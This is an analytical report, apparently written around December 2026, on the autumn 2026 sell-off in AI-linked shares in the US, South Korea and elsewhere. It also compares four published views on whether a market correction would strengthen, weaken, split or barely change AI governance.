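| 5 November | 7,354 | 5.9% | 24,315 | 11.9% |
| 20 November | 6,910 | 11.6% | 22,618 | 18.1% |
| 27 November | 7,298 | 6.7% | 24,130 | 12.6% |
| 4 December | 7,297 | 6.7% | 24,187 | 12.4% |

The midterm elections were on 3 November. The next day the Dow rose 3 percent, its best day after a midterm since 1982. But on 5 November the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent and the Nasdaq Composite 5.5 percent, and the VIX, the index of expected volatility, rose more than 65 percent, as Stanciuc reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Companies in the S&P 500 lost 2.9 trillion dollars of market value, a record for one day according to Euronews' *Global stock rout deepens* (2026). It was a record mainly because the companies had become so valuable.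 The index had fallen by a larger percentage in a day as recently as April 2025, and it fell 12 percent on one day in March 2020.

The sell-off worsened in the week of 16 to 20 November. The Nasdaq-100 lost 10.4 percent, its largest weekly fall since March 2020, and the main index of American chip companies lost 17.1 percent, its largest since 2001, according to Faisal (2026) in *Nasdaq 100 Briefly Slips Into a Bear Market*. On Friday the S&P 500 fell 3.7 percent, its seventh daily loss in a row.

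Investors were still willing to buy AI shares on Thursday 19 November, when Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, at 83 dollars each, in the largest offering ever made. The price touched 115.10 dollars that day and ended Friday at 88.30 (Troise and Veiga, *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, 2026). Buyers at the top had lost 23 percent in a day, but Anthropic kept the money it had raised, and investors who had paid the offer price were still ahead.

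The following week was Wall Street's best in more than a year. By 1 December the S&P 500 was 5.3 percent below its record, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026). On Friday 4 December it fell 1.5 percent, to within two points of its close a week earlier, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) put OpenAI's revenue at about 50 billion dollars a year, roughly the same as two months before and nearly 20 percent below its goal for the quarter. Shares in Oracle, which has built data centres for OpenAI, fell to their lowest price in more than three years.

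### Why the Kospi fell so much further than the FTSE 100

On 4 December the Kospi fell 5 percent and Japan's Nikkei 225 fell 2.7 percent, while London's FTSE 100 rose 0.5 percent, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026). The FTSE 100 consists mostly of banks, oil and mining companies, drug makers and consumer goods companies, most of which are little affected by OpenAI's revenue.

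In Tokyo, shares in SoftBank Group, an early investor in OpenAI, were up 15 percent earlier that day but closed down 7 percent after the news about OpenAI's targets. The Nikkei weights its members mainly by share price, not market value, so a few high-priced shares, including those of SoftBank and some chip-equipment makers, can move it a lot.

South Korea has two companies, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, that dominate the world's supply of the memory chips in AI servers and also dominate the Kospi. Park (2026), in *Black Friday*, reports that their combined value on the morning of 6 November was 1.894 quadrillion won, which was 2.280 quadrillion less than on 25 June. The June figure was therefore 4.174 quadrillion (the article prints 44.174, a misprint), and the two companies had lost 54.6 percent. Their share of the Kospi's total value had fallen from 57.1 to about 46 percent. These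 figures are enough to work out how the other Korean companies did:

1. In June the whole market was worth 4.174 / 0.571 ≈ 7.31 quadrillion won, so the other companies were worth about 3.14 quadrillion.
2. On 6 November the whole market was worth 1.894 / 0.46 ≈ 4.12 quadrillion, so the others were worth about 2.22 quadrillion.
3. The others had therefore lost about 29 percent.

Samsung and SK hynix account for about 70 percent of the money lost on the Kospi. But the other companies still lost 29 percent of their value, more than any of the main American indexes lost this autumn, so the weight of the two chipmakers can't fully explain the Kospi's larger fall. Some of the other companies supply the chipmakers. The rest of the gap probably has to do with who owned Korean shares and how they had paid for them.

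Between January and 27 November, foreign investors sold 224 trillion won (about 170 billion dollars) more of Kospi shares than they bought, according to Lee (2026) in *Korea's $8.1 bil. market stabilization fund may fall short of stemming rout*. Only about 55 trillion won of that came after the start of September. Most of the selling took place while American shares were still rising towards their records, and some of it was probably ordinary profit-taking after an enormous rise in Korean shares. Korean households were among the buyers, many of them using borrowed money. When prices fell, brokers began to sell the shares of customers who could not top up their collateral.

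### Seoul fell first

The Kospi fell 5.3 percent on Thursday 5 November. Its regular session ends at 3:30 p.m., eight hours before the New York Stock Exchange opens, so Korean investors were not reacting to that day's fall on Wall Street. US stocks had risen strongly in the previous session. AsiaOne's *Asia stocks crumble after AI rout rocks US markets* (2026) reports that Asian chipmakers and data-centre suppliers had already tumbled on both Wednesday and Thursday.

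The Kospi reached its highest close on 22 June, more than three months before the American peak, according to *Taiwan, China tap market rescue funds. Why won't Korea?* (Lee, 2026). On the evening of 4 November, the S&P 500 was less than 2 percent below its record, while the Kospi was already about 38 percent below its own. Four-fifths of the Kospi's fall up to 20 November came before Wall Street's first really bad day.

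This makes it harder to describe the Korean losses as a spillover from an American correction. It fits better with the previous section's objection to contagion tests, that the same news can hit two markets at once. The election result reached Seoul during trading hours on 4 November, and investors in both markets had to work out how a Democratic Congress would affect data-centre construction. An index that is almost half memory chips should react to that sooner and more strongly than an index of 500 American companies, some of which have little to do with data centres.

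Some losses also spread from west to east. On 6 November the Kospi opened lower after overnight losses in New York, fell more than 8 percent within minutes, and closed 6 percent down. On 23 November it fell another 3.3 percent after losses on Wall Street the previous Friday. The investment analyst Anna Wu told the Korea Times that month that the signal to watch was "not in Seoul" but in the price of American chip shares.

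American customers matter more to Korean chipmakers' shares than American share prices do. Samsung and SK hynix sell to Nvidia and the hyperscalers, and their shares fall when investors expect those customers to order less, regardless of which market is open at the time. The early Korean fall may also have had local causes that would have brought prices down anyway, such as the size of the rise before it. Nobody has yet properly separated these causes from the effect of expected American orders, and daily closing prices are too coarse for this.

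### Interest rates, the Iran war and Nvidia's troubles

Three worries about AI recur in the reporting on these weeks: whether the spending would pay off, whether politicians would restrict data centres, and, in September, whether the companies would slow down. Several other things were also going wrong then.

**Interest rates.** Rising government bond yields do not explain the fall in American shares after 6 October. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was about 5.3 percent that day, when shares peaked, and lower on 5 November (4.84 percent), 20 November (4.93 percent) and 4 December (5.02 percent). It fell on each of the three bad days as investors bought government bonds for safety and, on 4 December, also because a report showed that American employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November. Rising yields may have contributed to the Korean fall, which began while yields were still climbing.

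David Chung, who runs a Korean investment advisory firm, pointed to rising yields on technology companies' bonds in November as a sign that lenders were losing confidence in AI investment. A widening gap between those yields and the government's counts as an AI cause, but it would not show up in the figures above. The Federal Reserve is also unlikely to ease borrowing costs, as traders put the chance that it will raise rates again at its meeting on 8 and 9 December at about 95 percent.

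Since the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, Brent crude oil has swung between roughly 72 and 114 dollars a barrel. It was about 92 dollars on both 20 November and 4 December, near the middle of that range, and was falling on 4 December. On 1 December it jumped 4.6 percent, but American shares still rose. The war's effect on oil prices therefore doesn't match the days when shares fell, although the war is one reason that inflation and interest rates are high.

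The war probably matters more in South Korea, which imports nearly all its oil. An analyst at Samsung Securities told Park that the war would be the main economic factor for Korean shares and that worries about AI profits were excessive. Samsung Securities belongs to the same group as the chipmaker Samsung Electronics, so it has some reason to prefer that view.

Shares in Nvidia, the most valuable company in the boom, lost nearly half their October value at their lowest point. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job in November after some of the company's most advanced chips turned up in China despite American export controls, but he was reinstated later that month. In remarks prepared for Congress, he said that, as far as he knew, the company suspected of diverting chips had not done so. IANS's *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (2026) reported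 an investigation into Nvidia's accounting. On 4 December, a day after senators questioned Huang, the shares fell 7.8 percent after a report that Nvidia would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts.

Investors sold the whole industry, not only Nvidia. On 20 November Nvidia fell 13.8 percent, AMD 13.3 percent and Broadcom 12.1 percent. On 4 December AMD and Broadcom again fell about as much as Nvidia. If the cause were only a scandal at Nvidia, its competitors should have gained. The scandal could still have made the industry's fall worse, because Nvidia finances many of its own customers, so doubts about its accounts also raise doubts about theirs.

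Shares outside technology held up surprisingly well. On 20 November most of them rose, according to Troise and Veiga, even though the S&P 500 had one of its worst days of the year. The same happened on 4 December. A scare about war or interest rates would normally have pulled most shares down, so AI was probably the main cause of the American sell-off. The evidence that AI was the main cause of the Korean sell-off is weaker.

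### What other countries stood to lose

South Korea's economy has not fallen with its share prices so far. Its exports reached a record 121.6 billion dollars in November, more than twice the year-earlier figure, and chips accounted for much of the increase. The Kospi had lost almost half its value in the same five months. Customers order chips well ahead, so the export figures may not yet reflect a fall in demand.

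Kim Jin-wook, an economist at Citi, estimates that Korean households could lose 563 trillion won on shares in the second half of 2026 and cut their spending by 8.4 trillion won as a result. The spending cut would equal about 0.3 percent of the country's GDP. It amounts to about 1.5 won for every 100 won lost, which is between the cautious and the higher rates in the previous section. Kim compares it to the effect of raising interest rates by 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points.

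Taiwan depends on AI building at least as heavily. It exported about $640 billion of goods in 2025, roughly 70 percent of its GDP, and sent almost a third of them to the United States. TSMC alone made up more than 40 percent of Taiwan's main stock index at the end of that year. Even so, the index fell much less than the Kospi, possibly because TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips, whoever designs them, while memory chip prices have always risen and crashed with supply and demand.

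The ECB judged in November that **euro area** banks had no material exposure to a correction in AI assets, though they could still be hurt through their links with investment funds and other lenders, which own more of those assets. Households hold 440 billion euros of American technology shares, the largest direct exposure for which there is a figure.

The American companies' bonds in euros are worth much less than households' technology shares. Arise TV's *AI spending by US tech giants could squeeze euro bond market*, an account of a post on the ECB's blog, puts the bonds at around 40 billion euros. If they fell by a tenth, investors would lose 4 billion euros, as much as households would lose if their technology shares fell by less than 1 percent. The bonds matter more for their effect on other borrowers. American technology companies now account for almost 10 percent of new bonds sold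 in the euro area, and the post warns that this could raise borrowing costs for European companies and governments. A correction that made Amazon and Alphabet borrow less would relieve that pressure.

**Norway's** state fund is the clearest case of a government heavily invested in the AI boom. In August its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, told Norwegians to prepare for a severe fall and recalled that shares had lost 80 percent after 1929, according to the news agency NTB's *Tangen* (2026). In 2025 the fund's managers had run a stress test that included a scenario called an AI correction, in which the fund lost about a third of its value.

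The real losses are much smaller. On 6 November Money.pl's *Wyparowało 160 mld dol. Norweski fundusz stracił 8 proc. wartości* (2026) reported that the fund had lost over 160 billion dollars, about 8 percent, in just over four months, and blamed mainly American companies. That looks wrong. About two-fifths of the fund is in American shares, and the S&P 500 was 5.9 percent below its record on 5 November, so those shares can explain a loss of about 2.4 percent unless the fund's choices were unusually unlucky. Other causes show up clearly in the accounts for July to September:

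- Shares returned 0.5 percent, while bonds lost 3.5 percent as interest rates rose, according to the Chinese news service 财联社's *全球最大主权财富基金三季度亏损近300亿美元* (2026).
- The fund's value fell by 670 billion kroner, of which 472 billion came from a stronger krone, according to EconoTimes' *Norway's Sovereign Wealth Fund Posts Negative 0.5% Q3 Return* (2026).

The managers can do little to reduce the risk themselves, because the finance ministry sets the index the fund has to follow. They have given some big technology companies somewhat less weight than the index does. Their deputy chief, Trond Grande, said in October that a public backlash against AI, or an accident that slowed its adoption, would certainly hit share prices, but he did not think the danger had become systemic.

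**The Gulf states'** exposure is harder to measure because their funds own large stakes in private companies and buildings, which have no daily price. Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, MGX, joined a group that agreed in October 2025 to buy an American data-centre operator for about 40 billion dollars. Any loss on that investment will become visible only when someone revalues or sells it.

But some Gulf investors bought early. Qatar's state fund took part in a 2025 funding round that valued Anthropic at 183 billion dollars. The company was briefly worth more than 2 trillion dollars on its first day of trading, and about 1.5 trillion after falling the next day. Even allowing for the shares Anthropic has issued since the round, Qatar's stake should be worth several times what the fund paid.

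**China** has very little money in American shares. Its savers buy foreign securities mainly under official quotas, which totaled about $170 billion in mid-2025, less than 1 percent of China's GDP. Chinese chip and technology shares can still fall on the same news, and in early November the government judged the falls serious enough to step in.

### What governments did to steady prices

South Korea's government tried not to intervene in the stock market in the first weeks. On 19 October President Lee Jae Myung called direct intervention "undesirable". After the fall of 6 November, the finance minister, Lee Hyoung-il, said that agencies would prepare measures in advance and that the economy's fundamentals were "more robust than ever". The only intervention that day was an automatic 20-minute halt in trading on the exchange.

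The first real measure, aimed at reducing forced selling, took effect on 9 November. The government suspended until 31 January a rule that requires Korean brokers to hold collateral worth at least 140 percent of the money they lend to customers. Someone who buys 200 won of shares with 100 won of her own and 100 borrowed reaches that limit when the shares fall by 30 percent. The suspension gives borrowers time, but if prices keep falling, brokers will be left with loans that the shares no longer cover.

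Taiwan and China acted sooner, using state-backed rescue funds to buy shares after the falls that followed the American elections. Taiwan has used its fund ten times since 2000, and Wu thinks this habit lets Taiwan's authorities show support without admitting to a crisis. In South Korea, which had last used such a fund in 2008, buying shares would have looked like an emergency measure.

By 22 November the South Korean government had announced that it would prepare a stabilisation fund, make it easier for companies to buy back their own shares, and crack down on illegal short selling for three months. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply. Small investors wanted a complete ban, but the government had a reason to refuse. The index provider MSCI had complained in June about the burden of South Korea's short-selling rules, and its reclassification of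 the country as a developed market would bring in foreign money.

Five big financial groups, with other banks, brokers and insurers, have pledged 10.76 trillion won (about 8.1 billion dollars) to the stabilisation fund and began to pay in on 30 November. About 1 trillion won will be available at first. The government has contributed nothing and has not said when the fund will buy. The pledges equal 0.25 percent of the value of the Korean stock market, down from 0.92 percent in 2020, when the fund was first set at this size. Manishi Raychaudhuri, who runs an investment firm in Hong Kong, thinks foreign selling would absorb anything under 25 trillion won. Chung added up all the plausible buying, including by the national pension fund and by SK hynix of its own shares, and got 31 to 35 trillion won, well short of the 55 trillion that foreigners had sold since September.

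Just preparing a fund helped to calm the Korean market in 2020, 2022 and 2024, and it seemed to work again this time. The Kospi rose 4.3 percent on 27 November as investors hoped for the fund and foreigners bought more than they sold, according to Lee (2026) in *KOSPI surges over 4%, Kosdaq gains top 8%*. It rose another 6.2 percent on 30 November. But American AI shares were recovering strongly at the same time, which would have lifted Samsung and SK hynix with or without a fund. When those American shares fell again on 4 December, the Kospi lost 5 percent.

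## Four views of what a correction would do to AI governance

South Korea's government responded to the sell-off with measures for shareholders. How a correction would change governments' AI policies is harder to predict. Some people expect it to strengthen AI governance, some expect it to weaken it, and others expect it to divide the world into blocs with different rules. It might also change very little. Most of the arguments were written about Washington, often before this autumn, so applying them to Brussels, Seoul or Delhi requires further inference.

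### A correction strengthens governance

On this view, AI companies avoid strict rules because they are rich and politicians believe their promises, and a crash would take away both advantages. The full argument has five steps:

1. Companies hold off regulation by promising growth and by lobbying.
2. A crash makes the promises look foolish and leaves less money for lobbying.
3. People who have lost savings or jobs become angry with the industry and want politicians to act.
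4. Companies and countries with less to spend stop racing so hard, so each can accept limits without fearing that a rival will overtake it.
5. Lawmakers pass rules, and states sign agreements, that the industry would have blocked during the boom.

Most of this discussion appears in posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site popular with people who work on the dangers of advanced AI. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, Remmelt (2025) predicted that a crash would leave AI companies short of money and their executives too distracted to fight off restrictions. Journalists would turn against the companies, and public optimism would give way to outrage. Remmelt preferred preparing for a crash to waiting for an accident bad enough to alarm politicians, because such an accident would mean that models were already dangerous, and governments do not reliably act even after a near-catastrophe.

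A question on the same forum, *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, drew a more specific answer, which was to use the lull in lobbying and the public anger to secure international treaties and controls on large models. One suggestion was premarket approval, under which developers would have to define a model's uses in advance and have independent auditors check its safety tests. None of the other arguments extends to treaties between states.

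None of these writers argues that a crash would ease the race, so step 4 is a reconstruction of how that argument might go. A company that cannot raise the money for a larger model would lose little by promising not to build it. But a rival that still has money might see a chance to catch up.

Companies might also ask for rules themselves, as some of their leaders did in September 2026. קאהאן (2026), in *עמק הסיליקון גילה שה-AI מסוכן. בדיוק בזמן שנגמר לו הכסף*, a commentary on the Israeli news site ynet, accepted that the dangers were real but also suspected self-interest, because the companies were burning cash, investors were pressing them, open-source models threatened their business, and rules would hinder competitors. If so, a correction could make the big companies keener on regulation, at least on rules that cost smaller rivals more.

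### Asad Ramzanali's plan for after a crash

*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) makes the most developed case for using a crash to reform the industry. Asad Ramzanali directs work on AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University, and was a senior official in the White House science office under President Biden. He explained in Washington Monthly's *Get Ready for the AI Crash* (2026) that the industry's finances persuaded him a crash was plausible, and that he had not begun by assuming there was a bubble.

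Analysts at J.P. Morgan expected 5 trillion dollars of spending on AI infrastructure over five years, which they thought would need about 650 billion dollars of yearly revenue to pay off. The consulting firm Bain estimated that it would need 2 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about 17 billion in 2025. OpenAI alone now takes in about 50 billion a year, but that is only a thirteenth of the lower estimate.

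Ramzanali describes two kinds of crash. One stays mostly within the AI industry, like the crash of 2000, and the other spreads through debt to the whole economy, like the crash of 2008. Even in the milder kind, the hyperscalers stop building, lay off staff and pause research spending.

He has a list of laws for Congress to consider in response. Some would limit the practices that might cause the crash, such as circular financing, opaque debt and generous state subsidies for data centres. Others would use the crash to change the industry:

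- The government would take over data centres whose owners had failed and run them as a public cloud.
- A new agency would regulate AI and digital markets.
- A "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking, would make companies choose between AI software and the data centres and chips behind it, as The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble* explains.

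The last of these would matter well beyond the United States. Google develops models and runs data centres around the world, so its foreign customers would have to deal with two companies.

In *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026), the journalist Justin Hendrix introduces a crash as a "significant policy opportunity". Ramzanali, whom he interviews, is more guarded. He expects Congress to scramble after a crash and to shelve any broad reform that takes time to work out. He cites the 2008 financial crisis. The United States gained a financial consumer protection agency partly because Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed one before the crisis, but many of the larger ideas for restructuring banking came about five years too late. Congress settled for a system in which officials list the banks whose failure would endanger the others. Silicon Valley Bank, which the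 government had to rescue in 2023, was not on the list.

Ramzanali thinks a crash would create a chance for reform that lawmakers will probably waste unless they prepare. Senators from both parties have shown some interest. Vanderbilt Law School named Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, in the title of its event on his report, but that isn't evidence of what either expects a crash to do.

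His list also has little to do with the dangers of advanced AI. He mentions that AI might cause other crises, such as mass job losses or a national security incident, but focuses on finance. None of his proposals would require testing frontier models for dangerous abilities.

### People who warn of a bubble but do not predict new rules

Many writers want AI rules and also fear a crash. Some of them argue that the lack of rules is leading to one.

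Sinha (2025), in *The AI Deregulation Agenda Has Helped Create an AI Bubble*, starts from a speech in which Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, pointed out that significant deregulation came before the Great Depression, the American savings-bank failures of the 1980s and the financial crisis of 2008–09. Sinha thinks the same may be true of AI. The Trump administration has removed rules at home and presses other countries to relax theirs. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate then dropped. Sinha argues that safety rules would protect people and keep share prices closer to what companies can earn.

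The analogy is loose because Barr's examples concern finance, where weaker rules let lenders take risks with borrowed money, whereas rules on AI products would raise companies' costs and lower the profits that investors expect. Such rules might well restrain prices, but three financial crises are weak evidence that they would. A boom can also make politicians relaxed about rules, so weak rules may be a result of the boom rather than its cause. Still, the argument gives European or Asian governments a reason unrelated to safety to resist American pressure. It does not cover what lawmakers would do once prices had fallen.

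According to The News International's *Could a department of AI prevent an ai market crash?* (2026), Yerbol Orynbayev, a former deputy prime minister of Kazakhstan, wants the United States to create a Department of AI before a crash, as a safeguard. He wants it because so much of the US economy now depends on the AI boom.

Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, wants politicians to stop believing the AI industry's forecasts. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, he argues that anyone who accepts that AI is about to transform the world lets the companies set the terms of debate. His low opinion of what the models can do now looks mistaken. But he points out that a crash could happen even if the models are capable, because many data-centre loans fall due within a few years and the revenue may come too late. His longer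 report, *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges politicians to prepare to refuse the companies public money.

In *After the AI Bubble Crashes* (2026), published three days before the fall of 5 November, the economist Dean Baker sees "great opportunities" in a crash. He means public spending on schools, health care and childcare to replace the lost investment, not AI rules. He also wants failing companies to go through normal bankruptcy, which wipes out the shareholders but lets the useful parts of the business keep running. There would then still be an AI industry to regulate, with new owners.

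### A correction weakens governance

The opposite prediction is that a correction would weaken AI governance, because governments in a downturn usually want jobs and investment. A finance minister whose stock market has fallen by a third would be reluctant to impose new costs on the companies at the centre of the fall. Tax revenue would drop, and a new AI regulator is easier to cut than pensions. Companies would cut spending too, and safety research is an obvious target because customers rarely pay for it directly. Officials who already doubted the warnings about advanced AI would dismiss them as hype and turn to other problems.

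This argument is a reconstruction. Several people hold parts of it, but nobody has set out the whole chain in print. The point about safety research has the least support, and the closest source for it is Ramzanali's prediction that the hyperscalers would pause spending on research and other activities that bring in no money.

Donald Trump put investment first this autumn. The day after stocks fell on 5 November, he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" and would work with states that wanted data centres (Mollman, 2026, *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*). He blamed the fall on the voters who had just elected Democrats (Berkowitz, 2026, *Trump says voters should blame themselves for stock market rout*). Trump had pushed for rapid AI development long before prices fell, so this shows only that the fall did not change his mind. The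 pressure to protect the industry would probably be greater in South Korea or Taiwan, where chips make up much more of the economy.

Governments might also rescue AI companies, which would give them an interest in the companies' success. Karthik Tadepalli, replying to Remmelt on the forum, expected the US government to support its AI companies because of competition with China. Ramzanali told Hendrix that paying a technology company directly would be too unpopular, but that a "slow bailout" through tax breaks and overpriced government contracts might not be. A state that has guaranteed a company's loans has a reason not to regulate it harshly. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias, expects bailouts to cause more polarisation and perhaps real populist movements, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*. Populists could demand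 tougher rules, so a bailout that protected the industry at first might later help its opponents.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, makes the best argument that officials would dismiss AI as hype. He wrote *Bubble Politics* after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and many people found it disappointing. Leicht thinks that AI will change the world soon, but that a crash is at least plausible because investors have bet on futures that cannot all happen. Some have paid for enormous data centres in the Gulf that would run AI models for the whole world, while others have paid for every country to have its own. Whichever plan wins, investors in the other will lose money, even if AI succeeds.

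Politics then makes the fall in prices worse. AI companies need building permits, electricity, favourable copyright decisions and government contracts, and they get them because politicians think AI is extremely important. If the drop makes politicians doubt this, they offer less support, which frightens investors further.

According to Leicht, such a crash would damage policy in four ways:

- The people who have persuaded governments to take AI seriously would lose credibility, because they have based much of their case on investment figures and the most impressive results.
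- Policies that favour the industry would become harder to defend.
- Safety policy would suffer most directly, since the case for guarding against catastrophe depends on expecting very capable AI. It was already short of political allies.
- Politicians could dismiss the experts and win votes with crude attacks on AI.

The last point makes it hard to count Leicht's prediction simply as weaker governance. He expects careful rules on the most capable models to lose support while populist crackdowns gain it. Remmelt expects much the same, and both think a crash would make the public angry with AI companies and make warnings about powerful AI sound ridiculous. They disagree about whether the resulting laws would be good. Remmelt wants restrictions on the companies and cares less about which grievance produces them. Leicht thinks such restrictions would disrupt a policy debate that had been mostly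 reasonable.

Both also assume that people would take a crash as proof that AI had disappointed, but that depends on the cause. The September fall followed warnings that AI development was too fast, which gives people little reason to decide that the technology was hype.

Leicht advises people who work on AI policy to keep quiet for a while after a crash, because explaining that they had predicted only technical progress would sound like an excuse. He thinks a crash might also do some good by teaching governments to judge AI by what companies' most capable systems can do, including those used only internally, rather than by how well the latest product sells.

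### A correction splits governance

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025), a commentary from a London think tank, is about which countries' rules would prevail, while the earlier arguments are mostly about whether there would be more rules or fewer. It is also the only one concerned mainly with the world outside the United States.

One view held that large language models were reaching a plateau, with each increase in training spending bringing less improvement, and that AI companies had no clear way of making a profit. Once investors lost patience, American companies would shrink, raise their prices and look for customers with dependable budgets, above all the Pentagon. AI would become too expensive for much of the world.

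Chinese companies would then take the customers that American companies had given up. Chatham House thinks China could withstand a crash better because its AI industry draws on state money as well as private capital and concentrates on small, cheap, practical models. China has already won markets this way with mobile phones, solar panels and electric cars. Poorer countries with less foreign aid would have good reason to buy the cheaper product. Each system they built on Chinese models would make switching more expensive, until Chinese AI became the standard across much of the world. That would bring the risk of espionage and of hidden ways to disable the systems.

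In a scenario that Chatham House calls "only one hypothetical future", AI rules would follow the direction the technology takes. China would promote civilian uses at home and abroad, while richer countries concentrated on military uses and security. The United States might tighten its controls on chip exports to China. With both powers treating AI as a race, international agreement would become even harder to reach.

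Frontier models have improved enormously since December 2025, and progress has sped up, contrary to the premise of a plateau. But the argument doesn't depend on that premise, because investors can lose patience with companies whose models are excellent but whose profits are still years away, as the fall of 4 December 2026 suggests. A company in that position would still want richer customers and government contracts.

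The military part of the argument is weaker. Chatham House's evidence is the contracts that the Pentagon awarded to four American AI companies in the summer of 2025, which were worth at most 200 million dollars each. OpenAI now takes in that much in about a day and a half. Defence work would have to grow enormously to replace ordinary customers. The prediction of higher American prices also depends on the cause of the crash. If cheap competitors caused it, American companies would have to cut their prices to keep any customers.

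Lizzi Lee, who studies the Chinese economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, agrees that China is less exposed. She told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that China's approach to AI was closer to "industrial electrification" than to the dot-com boom. But Baker noted in early November that an index of Chinese AI shares had already fallen by 40 percent, even as Chinese models gained a larger share of the world market. This supports the idea that the models can spread regardless of share prices, but it also means that China can have a crash of its own.

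Europe does not fit either bloc well. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so a bloc organised around military AI would have little use for Europe's main AI law. There could easily be three sets of rules, or more, since India and the Gulf states buy from both sides.

### A correction changes little

It's possible that share prices have little to do with AI policy. In this case the argument runs as follows:

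1. Governments make AI policy in response to what models can do, to accidents and misuse, and to elections.
2. A correction does not change any of these very much.
3. AI policy therefore goes where it was already going.

This view is also a reconstruction, since no one appears to have argued it in print as a general claim. Several people have defended parts of it for other purposes.

Leicht gives reasons to think that models would keep improving. He believes that the largest developers are better protected than most AI investments, that many of their staff do not work there mainly for the money, and that companies have already committed most of the funding for the next few years of construction. He concludes that "we'll need good AI policy regardless". Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, similarly sees the sell-off of November 2026 as a judgement on how companies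 pay for AI, not on the technology. Many builders of telecom networks went bankrupt after 2000, but demand eventually caught up and people used the networks.

Readers of AI writer Benjamin Todd's newsletter have debated whether a crash would slow AI progress. One came to think that any effect might take a couple of years to appear, by which time new advances could have attracted new money. Another thought a crash might slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet.

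Some evidence also supports the idea that politics drives share prices more than the reverse. Nam (2026), in *Fears about an AI crackdown after midterms sparks a $2 trillion rout*, attributes the fall of 5 November to the election, as other reports did. By then, Mollman reports, voters in ten states had already decided 41 local and state measures on data centres, backing some form of restriction or ban in all but one. Berkowitz, though, calls the market's reaction unusually delayed, because prices had jumped the day after the vote.

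When AI shares fell in September, the United Nations Security Council was already expected to discuss AI the following week, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026), so the fall did not prompt the discussion.

The second step is the weak point, because it treats the causes of policy as more separate from share prices than they are. A correction deep enough to cause a recession would change election results. Much of the anger at AI in the United States is about electricity bills and data centres, which investors paid for. Croucher thinks that slower building might ease this anger, so a correction could remove one of the main reasons voters want restrictions. The claim that a correction changes little is therefore most plausible when the correction is small, like the American one this autumn. Politicians would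 find a crash on the scale of 2000 or 2008 much harder to ignore.

### The questions that divide the four views

The four views differ on how a correction would affect AI development, regulation, public spending and cooperation between states. Some of the entries below go further than any published argument.

| If a correction... | AI development | Regulation | Spending on sovereign AI | Safety cooperation |
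|---|---|---|---|---|
| strengthens governance | slows | becomes stricter | buys up idle data centres | becomes easier |
| weakens governance | continues with less safety work | is delayed, or becomes cruder | falls with tax revenue | loses urgency |
| splits governance | turns towards defence in the US and continues in China | differs by bloc | gives way to cheap Chinese models in poorer countries | becomes harder |
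| changes little | continues | follows elections and incidents | follows existing plans | follows incidents and diplomacy |

The hope that a crash would ease the race depends on lower share prices slowing AI development, because companies that can still pay for larger models have no new reason to stop. The claim that little would change depends on development continuing.

**Would governments regulate AI more or less?** Much depends on whether public anger outlasts the fear of losing jobs and investment, and on what people are angry about. A law against data centres near houses, for example, does nothing about dangerous models.

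**Would governments spend more or less on AI capacity of their own?** Cheaper chips would help only governments that could still afford to borrow. A cheap Chinese model might remove poorer countries' need to build their own, or give them a reason to build one so that they don't depend on a foreign supplier.

**Would states cooperate more or less on AI safety?** If both the United States and China were short of money, each might welcome an agreement that let it spend less. If only one were short of money, the other would have less reason to sign.

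## Would lower share prices slow AI development?

A lower share price does not reduce a company's cash, so Microsoft could buy as many chips the week after a crash as the week before. A crash would slow AI development only if it led someone to cut funding, such as investors in model developers, lenders to data-centre builders or the boards of hyperscalers. Whether a crash would ease the AI race therefore depends on how much they would cut and how soon the cuts would reduce the computing power available for new models.

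### From a share price to a training run

Training a frontier model can keep many thousands of chips busy for months. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent these chips partly with money from selling new shares. Suppose a developer worth 1 trillion dollars wants to raise 50 billion. The new investors get 50/1,050 of the company, or 4.8 percent. If the developer's value halves before the sale, they get 50/550, or 9.1 percent, and the existing owners may decide to raise less. Developers also pay researchers partly in shares, so after a fall in share prices they need more shares or more cash to keep the same people.

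Lenders watch share prices too, because a company with valuable shares can sell some to repay its debts. Hyperscalers sold more than 100 billion dollars of bonds in 2025, over three times their average for the previous five years (Eufinger and Sakasai, *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk*, 2026). The Bank of England expects their AI-related bond sales to exceed 305 billion this year (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). Lagarde wrote that these large sales had already raised the companies' borrowing costs in dollars and euros.

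Higher interest costs alone would not stop the hyperscalers. One extra percentage point of interest on 305 billion dollars of debt would cost about 3 billion dollars a year, less than half a percent of what the four largest plan to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. They would cut back sharply only if lenders refused to lend at all or managers lost confidence in the returns.

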